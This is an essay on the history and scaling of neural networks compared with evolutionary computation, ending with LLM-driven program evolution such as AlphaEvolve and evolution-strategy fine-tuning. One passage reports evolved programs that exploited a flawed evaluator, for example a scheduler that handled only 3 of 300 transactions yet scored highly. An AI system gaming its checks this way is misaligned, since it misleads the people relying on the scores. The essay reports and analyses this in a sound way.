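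Rosenblatt was more cautious in his technical work than the headlines were. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections and how to separate a figure from its background. He counted the figure-background problem among "the most baffling impediments" to progress.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published the critique *Perceptrons* in 1969. Minsky was a leader of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. The best-known limitation in the book concerns exclusive-or. Suppose a single unit has two inputs with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *t*.

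- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only one input on, the unit must fire, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
- With both on, the total is *w*₁ + *w*₂, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The unit fires when it should stay silent.

No choice of weights lets a single-layer perceptron compute exclusive-or, but adding one hidden unit solves the problem. If the hidden unit *h* fires only when both inputs are on, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

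A perceptron's fixed detectors could include *h*, so Minsky and Papert asked how much of the image the detectors would need to cover. They proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of dark points is odd only if at least one of its detectors is connected to every point. They also proved that a perceptron whose detectors are each limited to a small, fixed number of points cannot determine, on large images, whether a figure is all in one piece.

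These theorems are correct, but they do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to such networks would be sterile. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the simple machine typical, and that the potential of perceptrons was "still mostly unexplored". Neither side had much evidence, because nobody had a good way to train multilayer networks.

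### Why researchers left

Olazaran's interviews show that neural network research was in crisis before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the book popularly said to have killed the field. By the mid-1960s, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved from neural networks to adaptive filters and antennas, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute was turning to a robot based on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt and both groups had tried to train networks with several layers, but none found a good general method.

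Funding was also shifting to symbolic AI, which the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), backed. According to Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, the office had about $40,000 or $50,000 for such a project, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. The exact sums are uncertain, because a colleague at Cornell University remembered Rosenblatt receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year before the grants dried up.

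*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people read the proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI had gained control of money and authority. Neural networks later revived without anyone refuting the theorems, which supports this view. But Olazaran's 1991 thesis goes further and treats technical superiority as a result of winning a controversy, never as a cause. That is hard to reconcile with the thesis's own evidence that researchers couldn't get their machines to improve. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt while working at ONR, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless at the time.

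A forecaster in 1969 therefore had good reason to expect little progress soon, but not to rule it out for good. Exaggerated promises were a poor guide, because they came from both camps. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. (Minsky denied having said it.)

### Backpropagation and DARPA's bet

According to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, neural networks were in disrepute when Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work on them in 1972. A profile quoted in a reader's comment on Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015) says that Hinton's early support included $350,000 from a company descended from the RAND Corporation. The company's representative said it wanted research that either would not work or would not work for a long time.

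In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units, which gave researchers the method Rosenblatt had lacked. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits them with popularizing backpropagation, which others had discovered earlier. In 1987 about 2,000 people attended a neural network conference in San Diego.

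DARPA then commissioned a five-month study, which Widrow directed. Its panels heard about 250 presentations. The physicist Richard Feynman asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same jobs. The final report, DARPA (1989), repeats these questions. Researchers would also have done well to ask them before the Royal Road experiments. In his overview, Widrow warns that hype and extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over the field.

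The study concluded that hardware was holding back important applications. It projected systems with about 10¹⁰ connections, processing 10¹² connections per second, within five or six years. This was too optimistic, since even the fastest general-purpose supercomputer did not reach 10¹² arithmetic operations per second until the end of 1996.

Olazaran quotes Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, describing the bet on neural networks. Small networks performed modestly on small problems, and the belief was that large networks would perform well on large problems. Fields admitted that the theory was "not good enough to support that statement", so DARPA would look for evidence in experiments.

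The study proposed spending $390 million over eight years, though The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* put the figure at more than $400 million. DARPA approved $33 million for an exploratory phase. Olazaran gives its length as 28 months, while the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) gives 17. One goal of this phase was to compare neural networks with conventional methods on tasks such as speech recognition.

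Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, write that the program lasted eight years in total and that neural networks showed "clear superiority" in recognizing speech, military targets and sonar signals. This is weaker evidence than a published comparison because they give no figures and Alspector had served on one of the study's panels. Their claim about speech also seems at odds with later history, since another method remained dominant in speech recognition for two more decades.

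### Predicting a larger run at Bell Labs

The best early evidence about scaling came from AT&T Bell Laboratories, where a group had trained networks to read handwritten digits. Training on a full database could take weeks, and the researchers had many designs to choose from. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues proposed a way to predict the result of a long training run from shorter ones.

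They measured each network's error on its training examples and on new test examples. With more training data, the test error falls and the training error rises, because a larger set is harder to fit. In the simplest version of their model, both approach the same limit at the same rate:

*E*(test) = *a* + *b*/*n*^α

*E*(training) = *a* − *b*/*n*^α

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *a* is the error the network would approach with unlimited data, and *b* and α describe how quickly the error approaches *a*. The sum of the two errors is always 2*a*, and the difference is 2*b*/*n*^α.

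Suppose a network has a test error of 3.6% and a training error of 0.4% after 2,500 examples, and a test error of 2.8% and a training error of 1.2% after 10,000. The two errors add up to 4% both times, so *a* is 2%. The difference between them halved, from 3.2 to 1.6 points, while the data quadrupled, so α is ½. At 40,000 examples the difference should halve again to 0.8 points, which gives a test error of 2.4%.

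Cortes and colleagues applied the method to a new version of LeNet, the group's digit-reading network. They used three measurements on smaller training sets to predict that the new version, if trained on all 60,000 digits, would make less than half as many errors as the old one. They then carried out the full run, which was expected to take three weeks, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

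They also explained why comparing methods at a single dataset size can mislead. In an illustration, the classifier with the lowest error at 10,000 examples falls behind a rival once there are more than 15,000. Because a ranking at one size is weak evidence of the ranking at another, a forecaster needs to know how quickly each method's error falls as examples are added.

Koza's table of five computers and their successes lacked this kind of evidence, but the evidence was still narrow. The curves described how one network responded to more data on one kind of task, and each curve flattened at its own limit *a*. They could not show how far a larger network would lower that limit, or whether a network that recognized digits could learn to recognize a dog.

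### Reading bank checks

The digit work also led to a product. In the mid-1990s, NCR, a maker of banking machines, began installing check readers based on Bell Labs' networks. Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner reported in 1998 that the system was reading millions of checks a day.

According to their paper, a check reader was commercially viable if it could handle at least half of a bank's checks with an error rate below 1% and pass the rest to people. On 646 business checks, the new system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly with the same share of errors. By the late 1990s, according to a later review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, the technology was reading more than 10% of all checks in the United States.

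This was a demanding test, because customers notice when a machine misreads an amount. But evolutionary computation had useful products too, and the same paper showed that neural networks had no clear lead even at recognizing digits. LeNet-5, trained with extra distorted images, had an error rate of 0.8% on a standard test set. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates categories by the widest possible margin, had the same error rate when it was also trained on altered images.

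### What neural networks could not do in 1995

A skeptic in 1995 could point to many failures:

- Neural networks could not name everyday objects in ordinary photographs. The best image networks read small characters that other software had already found and centered.
- They could not recognize unrestricted speech on their own. The leading systems relied on hidden Markov models, which describe speech as a sequence of hidden states with probabilities for the sounds each produces.
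- They could not translate well or write a coherent page.
- They usually needed many labeled examples, even for tasks that people learn from a few.
- They rarely trained well with many layers.

The last problem had a known cause. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each layer by the slope of the unit's response, which is never more than ¼ for the S-shaped response then common. Unless large weights compensate, ten layers shrink the signal at least a millionfold (4¹⁰), so the early layers hardly learn.

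The theoretical objections were also reasonable. Training a neural network could end at different solutions depending on the random starting weights, and nobody could guarantee that any of them was the best. SVM training has no false optima, and it came with mathematical bounds on the error. Alspector and Dietterich say that SVMs, decision trees and Bayesian methods dominated machine learning for reasons like these until deep learning overtook them.

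Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made a different objection in 1988. Anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary, because the two thoughts are built from the same parts. Symbolic systems guarantee this ability by design, they argued, but neural networks do not. Their objection described the networks of the time fairly and identified something that a successful network would have to learn. It did not prove that a larger network could not learn it from examples.

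Two members of the Bell Labs group made bets on the dispute. In March 1995 Larry Jackel bet Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of SVMs, a fancy dinner that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large neural networks work. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks like those of 1995. Both men lost their bets. They had co-written the learning-curve paper, so people with the same evidence could disagree widely about what it implied.

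### The lean years and the Canadian program

In Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, Bengio recalls that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to pressure students to work on neural networks, because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers. Reviewers quite often did, for reasons that amounted to "We don't do neural nets anymore." Hinton told the BBC that the approach he thought was right "was regarded as silly" (*Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion*).

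The doubters had good reason to prefer SVMs on the data sets and computers they had. Rejecting papers because of their topic was harder to defend, since it made it less likely that anyone would notice if the evidence changed.

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. CIFAR gave it about $10 million over that decade. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng among its early members. The program's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

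The proposal's aim was to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton's predictions had been vaguer than de Garis's. In a 1992 article he predicted that neural network research would "sooner or later" converge on the learning methods that evolution had produced, and that many new applications would follow.

CIFAR's program had about $1 million a year to share among researchers in several countries, too little to buy much computing. It mainly helped a small community survive. CIFAR has an interest in stressing its own role, and it was not the only supporter. Canada's science research council had funded Hinton since the 1980s, and DARPA started a deep learning program in 2009.

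### Speech recognition from 2009

The first strong sign of change came from speech recognition. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used a network with many layers to set a record for identifying the basic sounds in a standard set of recordings. The recordings were short and the task was small, so this could have been another success on a convenient benchmark.

The result held up on much harder data. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft tested a deep network on recorded telephone conversations. The network replaced the part of a conventional speech recognizer that matches sounds to the states of a hidden Markov model.

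| System | Hours of training speech | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional recognizer | 309 | 27.4% |
| Deep network | 309 | 18.5% |
| Conventional recognizer | About 2,000 | 18.6% |

The first two rows show errors falling by about a third with the same data. The last row, from a 2012 review by Hinton and researchers from four laboratories, shows that the older method needed more than six times as much speech to catch up. The review also reported gains at IBM and Google.

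This was better evidence than a single record because several groups had repeated the result, engineers had refined the rival system for decades, and the advantage held on a large task as well as a small one. A forecaster who followed speech research in 2011 had good reason to expect deep networks to improve on other tasks with plenty of labeled data.

### ImageNet in 2012

The next test was image recognition. The annual ImageNet competition used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and the error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

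The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. Their entry used extra images from a larger ImageNet collection, but without them its error rate would have been 16.4%, still almost ten points lower than the runner-up's.

The network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights in eight layers and took five or six days to train on two graphics processors. Like LeNet, it was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation. Among other changes, its units passed positive inputs on unchanged, so the error signal shrank less as it passed back through the layers.

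Krizhevsky and colleagues also made a forecast, writing that their experiments suggested the results would improve if they simply waited for faster processors and bigger data sets. Koza had said much the same about genetic programming two years earlier. Krizhevsky and colleagues had somewhat better evidence, because they had tested the effect of depth. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error of the network's single best guess by about two percentage points.

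Their forecast was soon tested in public. As teams trained deeper networks, the winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. Faster hardware was only part of the cause, since people also improved the designs. The test images came from the same competition, so nobody could make the later results look better by choosing an easier problem.

### The scaling laws

Even after 2012, most researchers judged progress by records. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, measured whole curves instead. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In each area, error followed a power law:

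*E*(*n*) = *k* × *n*^(−β) + *c*

Here *n* is the amount of training data, *c* is the error that more data cannot remove, and *k* and β depend on the task. The Bell Labs curve for test error has the same form. In the new experiments, though, the researchers chose a suitable network size for each amount of data, so the curve described a method rather than one fixed network.

The exponent β was typically between 0.07 and 0.35. If *c* is negligible, halving the error takes about seven times as much data when β is 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when it is 0.07. Better designs usually shifted the whole curve down without changing its slope. Hestness and colleagues pointed out that existing theory did not explain these exponents, so what Jackel bet on in 1995 still had not happened.

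In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for language models. They measured loss, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. When neither network size nor data was a bottleneck, the loss depended on computing as follows:

*L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

*C* is in petaflop/s-days, and one such unit is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day. Doubling *C* lowers the loss by about 3.4%. For a run of 10 units, which was within the range they studied, the formula gives:

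(3.1 × 10⁸ / 10)^0.050 = 2.37

Now extend it to 3,640 units, the amount of computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3:

(3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.050 = 1.76

A loss of 2.37 means the network gives the correct token a probability of about 9% on average (geometric mean), and a loss of 1.76 means about 17%. OpenAI published its GPT-3 results in May 2020. The curve it fitted to its new runs gives a loss of 1.73 at the same amount of computing, although the text was somewhat different. The trend had continued over about two more orders of magnitude of computing with only small deviations.

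The advice that came with the formula did not last as well. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra computing on larger networks. With ten times as much computing, a developer should make the network about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted this formula, in which *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens:

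*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most tests.

The constant 1.69 also corrects Kaplan's formula by setting a floor on the loss. Without a floor, Kaplan's formula predicts a loss near zero given enough computing, which is impossible because nobody can perfectly predict the next word of real text. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in how Hoffmann's team had fitted the new formula, though their corrected fit still supported increasing model size and data about equally. Other researchers traced much of the disagreement between Hoffmann's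 and Kaplan's results to details such as which weights to count and how to set the learning rate.

These revisions changed how to allocate computing, but not the finding that more of it lowers the loss predictably. However, the formulas don't predict the loss at which a model will become useful for a particular task, such as solving a given math problem or writing a working program. They also came too late to help anyone who had to choose a method before 2012. The evidence available then included the Bell Labs curves, the check readers and, toward the end of that period, the results in speech recognition.

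### Money and standing beside evolutionary computation

Neither funding nor reputation consistently predicted which methods would scale. The known sums are incomplete, and some cover more than one line of research, but they show how often the funding advantage shifted from one method to another.

| Period | Neural networks | Evolutionary computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | ONR grants; ARPA preferred symbolic AI | Student experiments in Berlin; Holland's theory in Michigan |
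| 1988 to late 1990s | $33 million from DARPA for a first phase, then further funding | State-backed research at ATR in Japan; Koza's private money |
| 2004 to 2014 | About $10 million from CIFAR over the decade; a DARPA program from 2009 | About $5 million a year for BEACON from 2010; $143 million raised by Sentient |

Around 1990, neural networks were better funded and more fashionable than evolutionary computation. By the early 2000s they were probably less respectable, since Koza was using genetic programming to reproduce patented inventions while Bengio's students worried about getting published. From 2010, BEACON, a center for research on evolution in biology and computing, received about five times as much per year as CIFAR's neural network program.

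Neural networks declined despite the attention they received in the late 1980s, then returned after a period of neglect. A forecaster who compared budgets in 2011 might well have chosen evolutionary computation. The balance shifted quickly toward neural networks after ImageNet, and in 2013 Google bought the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had just founded.

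## Evolutionary search with language models writing the mutations

Once neural networks could write working code, researchers could put them inside an evolutionary loop. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced FunSearch, which it credited with the first discoveries by a language model on open problems in the mathematical sciences. In May 2025 it introduced AlphaEvolve, a much broader system. In both, a language model replaces the random mutation and crossover of genetic programming.

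### How the loop works

The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a candidate and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for improving the parent.
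3. Have a language model write an edit, which lists pieces of code to find and what to replace them with.
4. Apply the edit and run the evaluator on the new program.
5. Store the new program and its score in the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that the evaluator is the fitness function. Selection happens when the loop picks programs from the database. The database keeps separate subpopulations and good programs of many different kinds to prevent one early success from taking over, as happened on the Royal Road functions.

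| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from larger language models | None | Yes |

Davis, who reviewed FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, considers their basic idea the same. By his count, FunSearch succeeded on four mathematical problems, and AlphaEvolve succeeded on thirteen, as well as on matrix multiplication and some practical problems at Google.

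### From 49 multiplications to 48

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody found a method that needed fewer than 49, worked on ordinary or complex numbers, and could be applied to the blocks of larger matrices in the same way.

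AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. The starting program began with random numbers describing a possible method and used gradient descent to reduce the method's error. The evaluator ran each new program from several random starts on a range of matrix sizes. It rounded the numbers to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that the methods would be exact, and recorded the fewest multiplications any method needed and how often the program reached that number.

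Fifteen mutations gave the program smaller starting values, random noise to help it explore, and a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole or half values. It then found a method for complex matrices that takes 48 multiplications. The saving compounds on larger matrices. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with five levels of the new method takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 282 million. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

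Gradient descent therefore trained the language model that wrote the edits and was also part of the program they improved, while evolutionary selection determined which edits were kept.

Another AlphaEvolve program helps assign computing jobs in Google's data centers. It calculates *c*, the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and *m*, the share of its free memory. The machine's score is −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*), and higher is better. If a job would use half of each, the score is −3. If it would use half the processing power but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The rule favors machines that the job would fill evenly, which avoids leaving memory free on a machine with no processing power left. Measurements after Google deployed the rule showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which is stronger evidence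 of practical value than a benchmark score.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. For example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

### The obstacle that language models remove

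Evolutionary search on software had often stalled when the score improved only after several changes were in place. For example, the penalty in the matrix program needs code that measures the distance to the nearest whole or half value, a line that adds the result to the error, and a setting for its weight. A language model can write all three in one edit because its training data contained many similar pieces of code.

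In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write 8,000 separate programs for planning data transfers between clouds, and 61% ran well enough to receive a score. The random edits used by earlier systems would probably produce working programs far less often, except when the programs were very short.

Language models also allow a new kind of crossover. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) shows the model several good programs and has it work their ideas into the parent. This replaces swapping code between programs, which is error-prone.

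People still have to write the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. The loop therefore depends on a good automatic test, as Koza's circuit runs depended on a simulator.

### Open versions and a commercial product

Other researchers soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied OpenEvolve to research on computer system performance, where a simulator can score a program fairly reliably with little compute. The same group's *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) extended the work to ten tasks and three open search systems. Each search took at most eight hours and cost no more than $30, not counting the researchers' time.

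The largest gain came on a program that spreads the parts of a large AI model across GPUs. An unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory took 19.5 milliseconds, while the evolved one took 1.5 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The evolved program replaced step-by-step placement with operations on whole arrays and a zigzag pattern. But no system beat the published human design for planning data transfers between clouds. The best system's plans cost about 10% more on average.

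CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine mathematical problems. With the same language models and budgets, it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine.

Google also turned AlphaEvolve into a product, which Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced as a private preview for Google Cloud customers on December 9, 2025. An update to the announcement says it became generally available in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes uses that range from electricity grids to computing infrastructure. The release shows that Google expects customers to pay for the system, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method works than the savings measured in Google's own data centers.

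### How much evolutionary machinery helps

AlphaEvolve and its successors have many parts, including subpopulations, archives and rules for choosing parents. In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this structure helps or hinders as language models improve. They ran several systems with ten language models on three standard planning problems.

They gave each system a structure score, which adds up the number of components that steer the search, the number of different kinds of request the system makes to the model, and the logarithm of the total number of requests. They then measured how steeply each system's results improved as they switched to models with higher scores on general tests.

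| System | Structure score | Slope, shortest tour of cities | Slope, delivery routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

SimpleEvol has a language model write one program at a time instead of maintaining a population. After each attempt, the model receives the result and tries again, using a regularly updated summary of past attempts and the best program so far.

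The pattern in the table is clear, but Zhu and colleagues designed both the measure and the winning system. The measure also favors whichever system is already ahead, because it defines performance as 1 divided by the gap from a reference solution. Cutting the gap from 20% to 10% adds 5 to performance, while cutting it from 10% to 5% adds 10. The gaps support the pattern less strongly. With GPT-5-mini and 50 cities, SimpleEvol's tours were 4.8% longer than the reference, compared with 5.5% for FunSearch and 8.0% for ReEvo.

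Selection still mattered in a test with a weaker model, where removing the best program so far from SimpleEvol's prompt raised the gap from 10.0% to 14.6%. Better models may not always help. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that a model's general ability is distinct from its skill at writing useful mutations.

Assumpção and colleagues, by contrast, removed parts of CodeEvolve and found that its best results depended on several parts working together. A much larger study, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such findings may not carry over to other problems. It compared 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. The baseline repeatedly edited the best program so far. No design was reliably better across all 12 combinations, and versions of OpenEvolve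 generally did worse than simpler designs.

Rankings from small studies can also be wrong. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), an earlier paper by Oved's group, compared three evolutionary systems on the cloud-transfer task. EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reduced the loop to hill climbing. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, and the best edited version replaces that program if it scores at least as well. Random-mutation hill climbing also accepted ties, which allowed it to win on the Royal Road functions.

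One test was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Hill Sampling reached 2.635983 in under five hours with a fairly small open model, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It also slightly beat AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by Paul Erdős but fell short on a problem about sets of numbers. On at least some problems, then, record results don't require archives or subpopulations.

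### Comparisons with plain sampling

An even simpler method is to sample many separate solutions from the model and keep the best. Novikov and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the model the same starting program every time. Performance fell on both tasks, matrix multiplication and touching spheres. It also fell on matrix multiplication when they used only a small language model. The evolutionary loop and the stronger model therefore both helped, but the tests don't show whether the loop becomes more or less important as models improve.

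*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each. One method, independent sampling, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. These counts are uncertain because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

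How people set up the problem mattered more. On one problem where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that result. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Oved and colleagues made the most careful comparison of token use between evolutionary search and independent sampling. Researchers usually let each method generate the same number of programs, but evolutionary prompts are much longer because they contain earlier programs. On average, an evolved program used almost six times as many tokens as an independent sample. At a typical 23,000 tokens per evolved program and 5,000 per sample, 30 million tokens produce about 1,300 evolved programs or 6,000 samples.

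Each of three evolutionary systems ran 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run. The table gives the range of the three systems' leads over independent sampling.

| Task | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloud data transfer | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
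| Placing AI models on GPUs | 0% | 0% |

The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution did well there because editing a good solution keeps improving it for a long time.

The transaction figures exclude programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator. One system had appeared to beat sampling by a factor of five, but its best program scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted it. Evolutionary search keeps and copies programs that score well, including those that do so by exploiting such flaws.

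The small leads may understate the value of evolution. The evolved programs were still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly levelled off. A few percent can also matter a lot in mathematics. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record was only 0.07% better than the previous one, so a 4% lead could separate a new record from an ordinary result.

Evolutionary runs also waste effort. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs and found that about 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines they had already deleted. On mathematical problems, tuning the numerical settings of a program from partway through a run often matched or beat the run's final result.

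Language models have since settled open problems without any reported evolutionary loop. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In December, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The laboratories may have used some kind of search without reporting it. But both problems required proofs, because they involve infinitely many cases and no score from a finite set of tests could settle them. AlphaEvolve's usual method improves a numerical score and does not produce such proofs.

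### A comeback or a thin layer

These results support two readings. One is that evolutionary search has come back. It always had a workable way to select programs but lacked a good source of variation, and language models now provide one. The 48-multiplication method, Google's scheduling rule and the Heilbronn results all fit this view. Beck and colleagues describe even Hill Sampling as a simple evolutionary algorithm, and its rule for keeping a candidate is essentially the one Rechenberg and Schwefel used in Berlin in 1964.

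The other reading is that evolution adds little to a method that scaled. Gradient descent produced the language models, and the models write the programs. Populations and elaborate rules for choosing parents, which set evolutionary computation apart from hill climbing, have brought no consistent benefit. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of programs, compared with millions for FunSearch, and unlike FunSearch it benefited from larger models, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

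The second reading better explains why these systems became so much more capable than genetic programming. But selection still matters, because keeping and editing the best program helped a great deal on some problems. A better test would measure the loop's lead over independent sampling, with the same budget, across several generations of language models. If the lead grows as models improve, the loop is contributing something that scales, but if it shrinks, the loop is mainly making up for weaknesses that better models will not have. Zhu and colleagues varied the model but did not compare their systems with independent sampling. Oved and colleagues made that comparison mainly with one model, and their smaller tests with two others showed that the size of the lead depends on the model.

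## Evolution strategies applied to pretrained language models

AlphaEvolve and its successors evolve the programs that a language model writes. Evolution strategies can instead change the model's own weights, but until 2025 few researchers thought this could work for a model with billions of weights. Their doubt was reasonable, because the round-bowl estimate is about one evaluation per weight. By that estimate, a model with seven billion weights would need billions of evaluations, each of which requires running the whole model on a batch of problems.

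*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) tested this belief on fine-tuning, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to a task. When a program can check the answers, developers usually fine-tune with reinforcement learning. Two common policy gradient methods are PPO, which trains a second network to predict how well a partial answer will turn out, and GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question.

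### Thirty perturbations for billions of weights

The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues used a simplified version of OpenAI's ES with only 30 noisy copies of the model per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks about a thousand times smaller. Their version weighted each copy's noise by how far the copy scored above or below the average, instead of by the copy's rank.

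The table shows the percentage of problems solved by five of the seven models Qiu and colleagues tested. For GRPO, it shows the better of two versions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
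| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

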